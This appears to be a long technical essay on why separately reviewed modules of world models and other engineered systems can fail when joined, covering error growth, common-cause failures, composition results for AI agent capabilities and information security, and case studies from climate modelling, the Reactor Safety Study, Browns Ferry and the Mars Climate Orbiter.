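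Two parts that each damp errors on their own can amplify them together. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies learned models that predict both the state of each node in a network and the connections between nodes. Suppose each kind of error shrinks to 0.8 of its size per step when left alone, but 0.3 of each passes into the other. The paper's formula then gives a joint growth rate of 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so the errors may grow by 10 per cent a step.

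Rungger and Zamani (2015) point out in *Compositional Construction of Approximate Abstractions of Interconnected Control Systems* that the small-gain condition always holds without feedback. The error is then limited, but the limit can be large, because an error that passes through ten modules, each with a gain of 2, may grow 1,024-fold. They use the condition to replace each part of a system with a simpler one while still limiting the error of the whole. In their four-part example, engineers could not have computed a controller without this simplification.

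*Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), a survey, compares two versions of this method. In the first, the total error is a weighted sum of the parts' errors. In the second, each part's error is at most the largest of its own local limit and the errors it receives, each multiplied by its gain. If every gain is below 1, no part's error can exceed the largest local limit, however many parts there are. However, the second version requires looser local limits.

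A module's memory also forms a loop, carrying errors from one step to the next. If each step can multiply an existing error by up to L and adds a new error of ε, the error after H steps is at most ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives nearly the same formula, based on work by Asadi and colleagues. For L = 1.1, the limit is about 1,160ε after 50 steps, but for L = 0.9 it never exceeds 10ε, however many steps there are. In the bedroom module, L is 0.85 because the walls and the radiator pull the temperature back towards its resting point.

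Errors are hard to bound near a threshold. A fuse that blows at 10 kW has no finite gain at that load, because an error of one watt can determine whether the lights stay on. The modeller can keep the load well below the threshold or, when the load is close to it, model the probability that the fuse blows.

### Rare disasters

A model with a small overall error can still be far off on the probability of a rare event. Suppose a safety specification allows a gas explosion in at most one winter in a million, and the model predicts one in two million. If the model's total variation distance from reality is at most 0.001, the real probability could be about 1 in 1,000, which is 2,000 times the prediction.

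Average scores can hide a rare but large error. A module that is exact on 999 days out of 1,000 and completely wrong on the remaining day has an average error of 0.001. If the remaining day is the one with the storm, the module is useless for predicting storm damage. Boyen and Koller give a similar warning about their own result, which limits only the expected error. The error may be large after a very unlikely series of observations, and although it then shrinks quickly, a disaster may happen before the error has shrunk.

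Relative errors also multiply when a disaster requires several failures. Suppose an explosion happens only if five independent safeguards all fail. Each has a 1 per cent probability of failing, but the module for each predicts 0.5 per cent. Every module is off by only half a percentage point, but the model's probability for the explosion is 1/32 of the real one.

For rare events, reviewers therefore need a limit on the ratio between real and predicted probabilities. If every outcome of every module is at most 1.001 times as likely as predicted, any event in a model with 200 modules is at most 1.001²⁰⁰, or about 1.22, times as likely as predicted. An explosion predicted once in two million winters would then comfortably meet the specification. But the factor grows with time, reaching about 7.4 if all 200 modules run for ten steps.

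Such ratios are hard to measure. Estimating a failure rate to within about 0.1 per cent of its value requires observing roughly a million failures. If the failure happens once in a million trials, that takes about a trillion trials. It is more practical to overstate the danger on purpose. An imprecise module might give a safeguard's failure rate as between 0.5 and 2 per cent, and the verifier would use 2 per cent. This is safe as long as more frequent failures can only make the disaster more likely.

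*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to infer safety. It notes that models built around separate objects may miss rare objects, and that planners may favour actions whose value the model overestimates.

### How fast errors grow in learned models

Most recent measurements are of single models trained on data rather than models assembled from audited modules, but they still show which of these mechanisms matter in practice. Researchers usually feed a model its own predictions for many steps and compare the result with what really happened.

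*Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models* (2026) did this with models of intensive-care patients, while supplying the doses that doctors had actually given. The error of the best model, PhysioWorld, rose by about a fifth, from 8.52 after one step to 10.28 after eight. PhysioWorld kept nearly all of its advantage over a forecast of no change, while two strong general forecasting models lost roughly a third of theirs. The errors of two other methods diverged.

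The error of another method, CORAL, also grew slowly, but only because its predictions collapsed towards the average patient. Judged by error growth alone, CORAL would look robust, but such predictions are little use for identifying patients who are about to die.

The physics of the task also affects how errors grow. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), a model called MoSim had low errors at first, but they grew exponentially as the forecast lengthened. The errors of three other models grew less. In a task with a spinning object, the error fell over time, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

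Song and Cai compared seven kinds of network with 50 nodes each. Their theoretical upper limit on the error growth factor ranged from 8.7 for a simple chain to 225 for a network in which every node connects to every other. The fully connected network had the lowest typical error after 32 steps, and none of its three runs diverged. All three runs diverged on a network with a few highly connected hubs, although its limit was only 24. The limit therefore poorly predicted which networks would fail in this comparison. A small-gain calculation can show that a model is safe to use, but a model with a bad result won't necessarily go wrong.

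Better designs slow the growth of error. In *SkyJEPA* (2026), a model of a small drone makes its predictions in a compressed internal description. Around step 30, it added about 0.06 of error per step, compared with 0.14 for the baseline. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) rescales the signals inside its model, which limits how far a prediction can move in each step. The worst possible error then grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially, though the predictions can still be inaccurate.

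*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) also recommends returning to observed evidence at intervals. For example, a fresh thermometer reading removes most of the error that has built up in a temperature forecast. Such readings help an AI system that acts in short stages, but they can't help a verifier that has to approve a whole winter's plan in advance, because they haven't been taken yet.

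### When errors stay local

In the block of flats, temperature errors stay local. The walls cause an error in a room's temperature to fade over time, the loop between boiler and rooms has a gain of a half, and a margin of a degree or two can cover the remaining error. Reviewers can establish this one module at a time if each author declares a limit on the module's local error and its gain from each input, next to the units and valid range. A program can then compute the spectral radius from the interfaces without inspecting the modules' internals.

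Early in an epidemic, by contrast, each case might lead to two new cases a week later. An accurate module then has to double any error in the number of cases every week. After ten weeks the error is 1,024 times as large, and dividing the model up differently won't change that. The modeller can only shorten the forecast, update it with new case counts or give a wide range.

If the specification forbids a rare and irreversible event, low gains are not enough, because the total error over the whole period must also be small compared with the probability that the specification allows. For a limit of one in a million, reviewers will rarely have enough data to show this module by module. The modules therefore have to overstate the danger, and the verifier will reject some safe plans.

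## Which failures occur when every module passes review?

The hospital's grid supply and backup generator each fail on 1 per cent of days. The modeller treated these failures as independent, so the world model predicts total power loss on 1 day in 10,000. Suppose heat causes both kinds of failure. One day in ten is hot, and on a hot day each supply has a 10 per cent chance of failing. On other days neither fails.

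Each supply still fails on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of all days, so both modules are still right. But the hospital loses all power when the day is hot and both supplies fail:

chance of total power loss = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

That is 1 day in 1,000, or about once in three years, which is ten times the predicted rate. This is an interaction error, in which the assembled model predicts wrongly although every module passes its own review. It results from a common cause, a single condition that affects several modules and makes their failures coincide.

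### Why the records barely show it

Let f be a supply's failure rate under the day's conditions, which is 0.1 on a hot day and 0 on any other. If the two supplies fail independently once the weather is given, then

chance that both fail = average of f² = (average of f)² + variance of f = 0.0001 + 0.0009

The reviewers confirmed the average. Nine tenths of the risk comes from the variance, which neither module reports.

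With more backups, the model underestimates the risk of total power loss by a larger factor. If a third supply also failed on a tenth of hot days, the model would predict total power loss on one day in a million, but the real rate would be one day in 10,000, a hundred times as high.

One might hope to notice the mistake by comparing the assembled model with the hospital's records.

| | Predicted | Real |
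|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Only the grid fails | 0.0099 | 0.009 |
| Only the generator fails | 0.0099 | 0.009 |
| Neither fails | 0.9801 | 0.981 |

Because both modules are right about their own failures, the relative entropy over these four rows equals the mutual information of the two failures:

0.0023 − 0.0017 + 0.0009 = 0.0015 nats

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. The figure would be 0.056 if the two supplies always failed together, so by this measure they are nearly independent. The model is off by only 0.0018 in total variation distance. Anyone who judged it by its average fit would find it excellent.

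Waiting for more data helps, but slowly. At 0.0015 nats a day, collecting evidence of 20 to 1 against independence takes about 2,000 days on average. About 70% of years have no double failure, and the records from such a year usually slightly favour the incorrect model, which assumes independence, because the correct model assigned a higher probability to a double failure.

### Five other kinds of interaction error

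A process can also change something that its module's interface doesn't list. Suppose the hospital's generator stands next to the air intake of the operating theatres. The generator module correctly predicts whether the generator can carry the load, and the ventilation module predicts correctly when the outside air is clean. When the grid fails, the assembled model predicts that surgeons can keep operating, but in the real hospital exhaust fumes reach the theatres. The tenants' use of plug-in heaters in the block of flats was another undeclared side effect.

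Modules that share a resource can pass review separately and fail together if each review assumes the whole supply is available. Suppose a hospital's generator burns 200 litres of diesel an hour and its boiler burns 100, both from the same 10,000-litre tank. One reviewer calculates that the generator can run for 50 hours, and another that the boiler can run for 100. The safety specification requires 48 hours, so both modules pass. Running together, the two machines empty the tank in about 33 hours.

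The simplest kind of error is a mismatch of units, which has destroyed at least one spacecraft. Mismatched time scales are harder to see. A demand module might give the hospital's load as 600 kW, averaged over the day, while the generator module needs the peak load. Both use kilowatts and daily steps, so a unit check passes. At eight in the morning, when the lifts, kitchens and scanners are all running, the load reaches 950 kW and the 800 kW generator shuts down.

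Some feedback loops are missing from the diagram because they run through people. Suppose a grid operator warns customers when demand comes close to capacity, and many of them respond by charging batteries and cooling their homes while they still can. If each extra megawatt of demand leads people to draw a further 0.6 megawatts, an initial rise of 10 megawatts becomes 10 + 6 + 3.6 + …, or 25. A model without a wire from warnings to demand predicts 10. The small-gain calculation doesn't detect this loop either, because it treats a missing wire as a gain of zero.

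A module that is accurate within its valid range can also fail when the assembled model uses it outside that range. Engineers have tested the generator in half-hour runs at loads up to 800 kW. Then a storm cuts grid power for three days, and the assembled model uses the generator module to estimate the chance of failure at 600 kW. The load is within the tested range, but nobody has run this generator for three days, and its filters clog on the second day.

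### Two safe components and a forbidden goal

All these errors come from missing or misunderstood information, but *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that even complete and correct components can be unsafe together. Its model consists of a list of capabilities that AI agents may hold, such as reading a database, and a list of rules by which some capabilities unlock others. An agent's closure is the set of capabilities it can reach, found by starting with those it holds and adding whatever the rules unlock until nothing new appears. An agent is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

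The smallest example has three capabilities and one rule:

u₁ and u₂ together unlock f

where f is forbidden. In a bank, u₁ might be the ability to enter a payment, u₂ the ability to approve one, and f the ability to pay out money without anyone else's consent. An agent that holds only u₁ can't reach f, and neither can an agent that holds only u₂. A team of the two agents can.

Checking a particular team is easy because the time to compute a closure grows only in proportion to the size of the rule list. Spera also shows that deciding whether a team gains anything through rules with several preconditions is P-complete, which means that the problem can be solved reasonably fast but extra processors probably can't speed it up much. Spera concludes that reviewers can't divide this check into separate checks on agents or pairs. The three-capability example is a better argument that checks on single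 agents are not enough, because P-completeness concerns the speed of parallel computers, not what each reviewer sees.

Two further claims in the paper appear to be wrong. One is Spera's claim that recognising a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method is known. A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set of capabilities that becomes safe if it loses any member. Under the paper's own definitions, one can recognise such a set by computing the closure of the whole set and then the closure with each member left out. For 20 capabilities, that takes 21 quick runs. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets is hard, because there may be so many. If a forbidden goal needs 20 ingredients and each has two possible sources, there are 2²⁰ such sets, or about a million.

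Spera also claims that capabilities have diminishing returns, so that each one adds less the more an agent already has. The smallest example contradicts this, because adding u₁ to an empty set extends the closure by one capability, but adding it to a set that contains u₂ extends it by two. The paper's performance guarantee for choosing new capabilities one at a time depends on diminishing returns.

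The main theorem holds despite these mistakes, but only in a narrow setting where capabilities never run out, rules always work, nothing has a quantity or a probability, and the list of rules is complete. Spera acknowledges that the effect is not new, since security engineers have studied for decades how attackers combine harmless permissions into a dangerous one.

The theorem also shows only that it is not enough to check what each component can do alone. Contracts also include assumptions about connected components. The contract for the agent that enters payments would have to include the assumption that no connected agent can approve them without a person's consent, and the wiring check would fail as soon as someone connected the approving agent. The theorem is therefore compatible with the assume-guarantee results, but it does rule out approving modules one by one and then connecting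 them freely.

Rules with several preconditions seem to be common in practice. Spera examined 900 recorded tasks in which AI systems use software tools, drawn from two public collections, and found such rules in 42.6 per cent of them. An automatic procedure supplied the labels for one of the collections, and two people checked a tenth of those labels. The figure does not measure how often a combination does harm, and tool use is only loosely similar to a world model.

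### Generative effects

According to Spera, the failure can't arise if every rule has a single precondition. That is true when all components share one fixed list of rules. But modules of a world model bring their own rules, and then even single-precondition rules can cause the failure.

*Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (Fong and Spivak, 2018), a textbook on applied category theory, gives an example in which an official wants to know whether a disease could pass from an infected person to a vulnerable one. One local authority's records show contact between the infected person and a third person, and another authority's records show contact between that third person and the vulnerable one. Each authority correctly reports that its own records show no route from the infected person to the vulnerable one. If the official combines only these reports, she concludes that there is no route,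 even though the combined records show one.

Let A and B be the two sets of records, A ∨ B the joined records, and Φ the observation "there is a route", which is true or false. Fong and Spivak call it a generative effect when

Φ(A) or Φ(B) differs from Φ(A ∨ B)

Module-level review is also an observation of this kind. It reduces each module to "passes" or "fails" and discards details that may affect how the whole behaves.

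The idea comes from Elie Adam's doctoral work. Adam and Dahleh (2019), in *On the mathematical structure of cascade effects and emergent phenomena*, use the word "veil" for whatever hides part of a system from the observer. In their simplest example, one system consists of the rule "if A is infected, B becomes infected", and another of the fact "A is infected". An observer who looks only at the final infections sees none in the first system and only A infected in the second. When the systems are joined, both A and B are infected, because the fact triggers the rule. A module with a dangerous response to an unusual input can likewise look harmless when a reviewer simulates it alone.

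If adding parts never makes an unsafe system safe, a theorem in *Seven Sketches* implies that yes-or-no reviews of the parts are enough exactly when one largest safe system contains all the other safe ones. A reviewer could then compare each module with that system, and modules that each fit inside it would also fit when joined. Alice has no such system. She can accept a link from the infected person to the third person, or from the third person to the vulnerable one, but any system that contains both links is unsafe. Limits on shared resources also violate the condition. If the generator can power either the laundry or the air conditioning but not both, there are two largest safe systems.

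Fong and Spivak point out that Alice can solve her problem only with a more detailed observation that includes the third person. Each authority would have to report every contact that could be part of a longer route. In a world model, that means putting more information into the interface.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that when AI agents can message each other, no list of approved agents can include both members of every safe pair without also including both members of some unsafe pair. A stricter list could still keep out unsafe pairs, if people accept that it excludes some agents that would have been safe together.

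### When connected systems leak secrets

Computer security has an example of such a stricter standard. The question goes back to McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report he later co-wrote for the US Air Force, explains it with two small systems. The report considers systems that handle both secret and public messages, and defines a system as secure if the public messages never let an outsider rule out any sequence of secret inputs.

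System A receives and sends secret messages, then sends the public message "stop" and publishes whether the number of secret messages before "stop" was odd or even. An outsider learns nothing about the secret inputs from this, because A can also send secret messages of its own at any time, and one more would have changed the answer. System B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" instead of sending it.

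Engineers then connect A and B, so that each receives the other's secret messages and B receives "stop" from A. If three secret messages pass between them and nothing else happens, both publish "odd". If A also receives one secret input from outside, it counts four messages and publishes "even", while B still publishes "odd". An outsider who sees the outputs differ can tell that somebody has sent a secret input, so the combined system is insecure even though A and B were each secure alone.

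McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, proposes a stricter property called restrictiveness. If each system in a connected collection has this property, the whole collection has it too. A secret input must not change the part of a system's state that determines its public behaviour, so the system must respond to a public input the same way whether or not a secret input came just before. System B breaks this rule. If a secret input arrives immediately before "stop", B has no time to send a message that would hide it, and the answer changes. A reviewer applying this rule would therefore reject B without examining A.

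Restricting how systems are connected can also help. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, prove McCullough's conjecture that noninterference, a related property, still holds when systems are connected without feedback. They also give a way to preserve it when the connection includes feedback. Systems A and B form a feedback loop, since each sends secret messages to the other.

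These difficulties don't affect a limit on room temperature, because a single winter's readings show whether the limit held. But secrecy depends on what else could have happened without the outsider noticing a difference. If a safety specification requires that an AI system not reveal patients' diagnoses, the contract rules for temperatures and loads are not enough, and reviewers need a property like restrictiveness.

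Brackin and colleagues prove that restrictiveness is preserved when components are connected, but they assume that the components' behaviour is correlated only through the messages they exchange. The proof therefore doesn't cover the hospital's two power supplies, which exchange no messages but are correlated by the heat.

### Which errors would better interfaces remove?

Many interaction errors would come to light if authors declared more about each module and a program compared the declarations.

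| Error | Declaration that would expose it | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | The conditions under which the failure rate changes, such as heat | A cause that no author has noticed |
| Undeclared side effect | For each variable in the model, whether the module changes it | An effect on something that is not a variable, such as the air at the intake |
| Shared resource | How much the module uses, and from which tank, cable or repair crew | One tank listed under two names |
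| Mismatched units or time scales | The unit, the time step, and whether the figure is an average or a peak | Two authors who mean different things by the same word |
| Unmodelled feedback | Everything the process responds to, including warnings and prices | A habit that people acquire after the author has finished |
| Use outside the valid range | Limits for every test condition, including how long the tests lasted | A condition that testers never varied or wrote down |

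Better interfaces help most with units, time scales, ranges and resources, where somebody already knows the relevant fact and only has to record it in a fixed format. Hardware and software designers already automate such checks. *A Type System for Communication-Safe Hardware Design* (2026) defines two parts of a chip as properly synchronised if, whenever one intends to exchange a message, the other can complete the exchange in the same clock cycle. *Safe Composition of CFSM Systems via Partial Gateways* (2026) covers groups of communicating programs that engineers join through one member of each group. Most properties survive the joining only if these members are never in a state where both sending and receiving are possible. Such rules work well because engineers can decide what a chip or a program may exchange, which they cannot do for the effects of a heatwave.

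Detecting a common cause depends largely on what testers record. Suppose the generator's 1 per cent failure rate comes from 1,000 test runs, and the ten or so failures all happened on hot days. Testers who recorded the temperature would see the pattern, and the generator's author could declare in the module's interface that failures depend on heat. If the grid's author declares the same dependence, a program can connect both modules to a shared weather variable, and the assembled model then gives the correct 1 in 1,000. If the testers didn't record the temperature, the generator's author would have no data showing that dependence to declare.

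Side effects and feedback are harder still. In a model with 100 modules and 300 variables, its authors would have to answer 30,000 questions of the form "does this module change that variable?" Nearly all the answers would be no, and after the first fifty an author is likely to answer the rest without thinking. An AI system could answer them all more carefully, but somebody would have to check its answers.

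With a simple change to the interface, the software could refuse to multiply two failure rates unless the module authors have declared why the failures are independent. Otherwise, it would use a bound that holds however the failures are related, which for the hospital is 1 day in 100. If the safety specification requires a lower rate, the modeller has to find out how often the two supplies fail together.

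## What happened when separately tested models were joined?

Climate scientists, nuclear engineers and spacecraft teams have long assembled large calculations from parts that different groups wrote and tested. They divided the work, described interfaces and reviewed the parts, but seldom used formal contracts. Three well-documented cases show which errors occurred and how people found them. We can't use these cases to estimate how often joining goes wrong, because people document trouble more thoroughly than success.

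### Climate models that drifted

A coupled climate model joins a model of the atmosphere to a model of the ocean. The atmosphere model takes the sea surface temperature as input and calculates the wind, rain and heat that reach the ocean. The ocean model uses these to calculate the new sea surface temperature, so the two form a feedback loop. Researchers first coupled such models in the late 1960s.

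Before coupling an atmosphere model to an ocean model, modellers test and adjust each one alone. They give the atmosphere model observed sea temperatures, and they give the ocean model fixed winds, rainfall and sunlight. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 23 modelling centres, of which 83 per cent adjusted the atmosphere and land this way and 48 per cent adjusted the ocean model on its own.

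When the atmosphere model is tested alone, the modellers fix the sea temperature, so it stays the same even if the model sends slightly too much heat into the sea. In the coupled model, the extra heat warms the ocean, the warmer ocean changes the atmosphere, and the simulated climate drifts. An imbalance much smaller than the accuracy of the observations is enough to push a coupled model into an unrealistic state, according to the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Comparing each model separately with measurements therefore could not have ruled out the drift.

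Changes in the Earth's energy balance that are smaller than the uncertainty about clouds can noticeably alter a coupled model's temperature. A change of 1 watt per square metre typically shifts the model's average temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 degrees. Clouds cool the Earth by about 20 watts per square metre, and Hourdin and colleagues put the uncertainty in that figure at several watts.

A short joint test would also have missed much of the problem. In 2001 the IPCC's *Working Group I* reported that the atmosphere, the land and the upper ocean settle within 5 to 50 years, but the deep ocean goes on changing for centuries or millennia. Errors in saltiness are especially persistent because a sea surface that is too fresh doesn't directly reduce the rain that falls on it. Persistent freshening near the poles could shut down the ocean circulation that carries heat northwards in the Atlantic.

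### Artificial fluxes

Modellers stopped the drift with flux adjustments, extra heat and fresh water that they inserted between the atmosphere and ocean models. They chose amounts that kept the simulated climate close to the present one. These additions correspond to no physical process, and the IPCC noted that they were often as large as the average fluxes they corrected.

After that, a good match with today's climate was no longer evidence that the two halves were right. The IPCC also cites work by Marotzke and Stone showing that correcting the surface temperature doesn't necessarily correct the processes that determine the climate's response to greenhouse gases, which is what people wanted the models to predict.

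Two models from Britain's Hadley Centre illustrate the trade-off. The older one, HadCM2, matched observed sea temperatures closely with flux adjustments and less well without them. Its successor, HadCM3, ran without adjustments. Its temperature errors were generally below 2 degrees and kept the same pattern for several centuries, but they were larger than those of the adjusted HadCM2. Ranking the models by their fit to the present would have favored HadCM2, even though its close fit came from corrections with no physical basis.

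It is less clear how much the adjustments harmed forecasts. *The climate response to CO2 of the Hadley Centre coupled AOGCM* (Gregory and Mitchell, 1997) compared the model with and without them. Such comparisons showed different responses, but the IPCC couldn't tell whether the difference came from the adjustments or from the errors in the unadjusted model.

About half the coupled models in the IPCC's 2001 assessment ran without flux adjustments, and by 2007, according to the IPCC, nearly all did. Modellers had improved both the atmosphere and the ocean components, and the simulated heat flows now roughly balanced without adjustment. This is good evidence for working in modules, since improving the parts eventually improved the whole. But it took about three decades, during which modellers could see errors in the coupled model and trace them to a component. The IPCC found that clouds were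 the worst part of the older atmosphere models.

Critics argued that modellers had hidden the correction by adjusting uncertain numbers in the radiation calculations. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, replies that choosing a value within reasonable bounds is quite different from inserting an artificial flux. The reply is sound if the bounds come from separate evidence about the process, because a modeller who bases them on the final fit is still correcting the model's output.

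### Errors that cancel

Modellers call this choice of values tuning, and 22 of the 23 centres in the survey did it. They typically adjust a value such as the speed at which ice crystals fall to reach a target balance between the energy that reaches the Earth and the energy that leaves it. If the crystals fall faster, the simulated Earth has fewer ice clouds, so it absorbs more sunlight and loses more heat to space.

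Hourdin and colleagues warn that tuning can make a model "right for the wrong reasons", and they give a simple formula that shows how. If F is the net heating from human activity and k is the extra heat that the deep ocean and outer space take up per degree of warming, then

warming ≈ F / k

Greenhouse gases raise F by a fairly well-known amount. Aerosols, which are small particles such as soot and sulphates, lower it by an uncertain amount. Suppose two models have the following values, in watts per square metre.

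| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Heating from greenhouse gases so far | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Cooling from aerosols | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| k, per degree | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Warming so far | 0.8 °C | 0.8 °C |
| Warming after 3 more watts from greenhouse gases | 2.3 °C | 2.8 °C |

Both models reproduce the past exactly. If model A is correct, two of model B's modules are wrong, and their errors have cancelled so far but will stop cancelling once greenhouse gases dominate.

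Something like this may have happened. In 2007 Kiehl found that climate models with a strong response to heating tended to have less heating, so their simulations of the twentieth century were more alike than expected. Hourdin and colleagues add that other explanations are possible and that the pattern was less clear in later models. Modellers disagree about using the historical record. In the survey, 35 per cent rated twentieth-century warming very important or decisive as a target, while 30 per cent would not consider it during development.

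Evidence about one module can reveal that a model's good fit depends on an unrealistic setting. A model from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton produced too little warming over the twentieth century because aerosols made its clouds cool the Earth strongly. Its developers later found that letting smaller cloud droplets turn into rain made the result more realistic, but the droplets had to be smaller than observations supported.

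Cancelling errors also make it harder to improve a model. If a modeller replaces a poor cloud module with a better one, the assembled model may get worse, because another module's error is no longer cancelled. Contracts make such replacements safe, but nobody has shown that the modules in a tuned model satisfy any contract separately. Coulon–Decorzens is investigating a possible example, in which tuning introduces errors in the clouds to compensate for an inaccurate radiation calculation.

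Climate scientists have developed some remedies. History matching rules out parameter values that give unacceptable results and keeps the rest, so modellers don't have to pick a single best fit. Modellers can also make the simulated winds follow observed winds, then compare simulated clouds with observed ones day by day, before errors in the circulation build up. The IPCC reports that many centres also use the same coupling software, OASIS, to pass quantities between the atmosphere and ocean grids.

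### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers wanted to know the probability of an accident that had never happened. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 was the first large attempt to calculate it from parts. By the NRC's account, the project took three years and cost $3 million. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, directed it with Saul Levine, a government official.

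His team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with an event such as a broken pipe and branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works back to the failed pumps, valves or human actions that could cause it. Analysts estimate a failure rate for each item at the bottom, then multiply and add these rates to estimate how often the whole system fails. Where reactors had too short a history, the team used failure records for similar equipment elsewhere.

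Critics attacked the results so strongly that the NRC appointed an outside group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound. They couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that it had greatly understated the uncertainty. Failures with a common cause might have made the real risk higher, while operators' skill in an emergency, which the study gave little credit, might have made it lower. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, was more favourable. It concluded that the study had understated the risk by less than a factor of four, if at all, and had more likely overstated it.

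The reviewers also called the study "inscrutable" because they found it very hard to follow any one calculation through the report, even though the work was divided into trees. Most of the public and policymakers read only a summary, which played down the uncertainty.

Common causes can also leave engineers without warning of an accident. Lewis and colleagues give the example of an accident that needs three independent failures, each with a probability of 1 in 100. The first two failures would occur together about a hundred times for each accident. A common cause can produce all three at once, without earlier near-accidents to learn from.

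The study looked for common causes, but only in event trees it had already selected. Suppose an accident requires five failures. If an analyst assumes they are independent, the accident seems so unlikely that the analyst drops it from the list, and nobody later checks whether a fire could cause all five. World modellers could make the same mistake if they deleted weak connections to save computing time before looking for common causes.

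### The fire at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was using a lit candle to look for air leaks. According to the NRC, the flame set fire to a temporary polyurethane seal where cables passed through a wall. The fire spread through the room below the control room, where cables for many systems ran close together. The fire disabled every emergency core cooling system for one reactor and most of those for a second (Lochbaum, 2016, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*).

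The plant had two separate sets of safety equipment so that one could take over if the other failed. The fire damaged both, which Nuclear Engineering International describes as unexpected. Builders had broken the rules for separating the two sets of cables, so a model based on the design documents would not have matched the real plant. Operators saved the reactor by improvising with pumps meant for other purposes.

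Lewis and colleagues concluded that nobody reading the Reactor Safety Study would have picked out fire as an important way for an accident to start. They were just as critical of the study's calculation of what might have happened at Browns Ferry. Four relief valves, which operators needed to keep the pressure low, had failed after five and a half hours. The study treated the failure as random, with an average time of five and a half hours, and so arrived at a 63 per cent chance that the valves would fail earlier:

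1 − e⁻¹ = 0.63

The four valves ran on compressed air from one tank, and the tank was empty. Lewis and colleagues point out that the same formula gives a car that went 250 miles on its last tank of petrol about a one in seven chance of going 500 on the next. The analysts had correctly recorded when the valves failed, but they needed to know about the shared air tank to predict the failures.

*Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976), a report by an NRC review group, proposed improvements in fire protection, and new regulations followed.

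### Putting a number on common causes

To account roughly for common causes, the Reactor Safety Study calculated one probability as if the failures were independent and another as if they always coincided, then took a value between the two, usually the geometric mean. For the hospital's two power supplies, this method gives total power loss on 1 day in 1,000. That happens to be the real rate, but the method doesn't guarantee a match.

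Engineers later developed models that use failure records. The simplest is the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable the whole group. If each of n components fails with probability q, then

chance that all fail ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

With three pumps, q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that all three fail is about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 1,000,000 for independent pumps. A fourth pump would hardly help, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the first term. The more detailed alpha-factor model estimates separately how often exactly two, three or more components fail together.

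One plant rarely has enough double failures to estimate β, so analysts pool records from many plants with similar pumps. The models also work best for groups of similar equipment. They are of little use for a fire that burns through the cables of pumps, valves and instruments at once, so engineers study fires separately and record which cables run through each room.

For causes of that kind, Lewis and colleagues recommended dealing with the initiating events directly. They listed eight, including fires, earthquakes, floods and human error, and thought that most such events were known and could be counted. That is plausible for a building full of pipes and cables, but much less so for an economy or for a world in which AI systems are a new common cause.

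### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998. During the nine-month flight, its thrusters fired now and then to slow the spinning wheels that kept it pointing in the right direction. Each firing also changed the orbiter's course slightly. Software on the ground calculated the push from each firing and wrote it to a file, and navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used the file to work out where the spacecraft was.

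The interface document required the impulse of each thruster firing in newton-seconds. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the ground software gave it in pound-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the effect of every firing by that factor. The spacecraft's onboard software made the same calculation correctly.

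A second misunderstanding made the first one worse. The orbiter had a solar panel on only one side, so sunlight kept turning it. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft daily to cancel this effect, then decided the flip was unnecessary. They didn't tell the navigators, and the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected.

The error showed up in the data months before the loss. For the first four months, the files had so many format errors that the navigators couldn't use them. Within a week of getting the first usable files in April 1999, they saw that something was wrong with the calculated effect of the firings. But they could directly measure the spacecraft's speed only along the line towards Earth, and most of the push was at right angles to it. They discussed the discrepancy by email but didn't report it through the formal system for anomalies.

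The orbiter was supposed to pass Mars at a height of 226 kilometres. In the last week the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. The spacecraft could survive down to about 80. Engineers discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise its path, but they had never prepared one. Contact ended on 23 September, and later calculations put the closest approach at 57 kilometres. Six days after the loss, engineers found the mistake in the units.

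A program that compared the declared unit with the unit in the file could have caught this error, if the file included its unit. The interface document didn't prevent the error because nobody checked the software against it. NASA's investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end, and the navigators didn't know until long after launch that the spacecraft was sending its own, correct figures to Earth. Comparing those figures with the tracking data early on might have revealed the problem.

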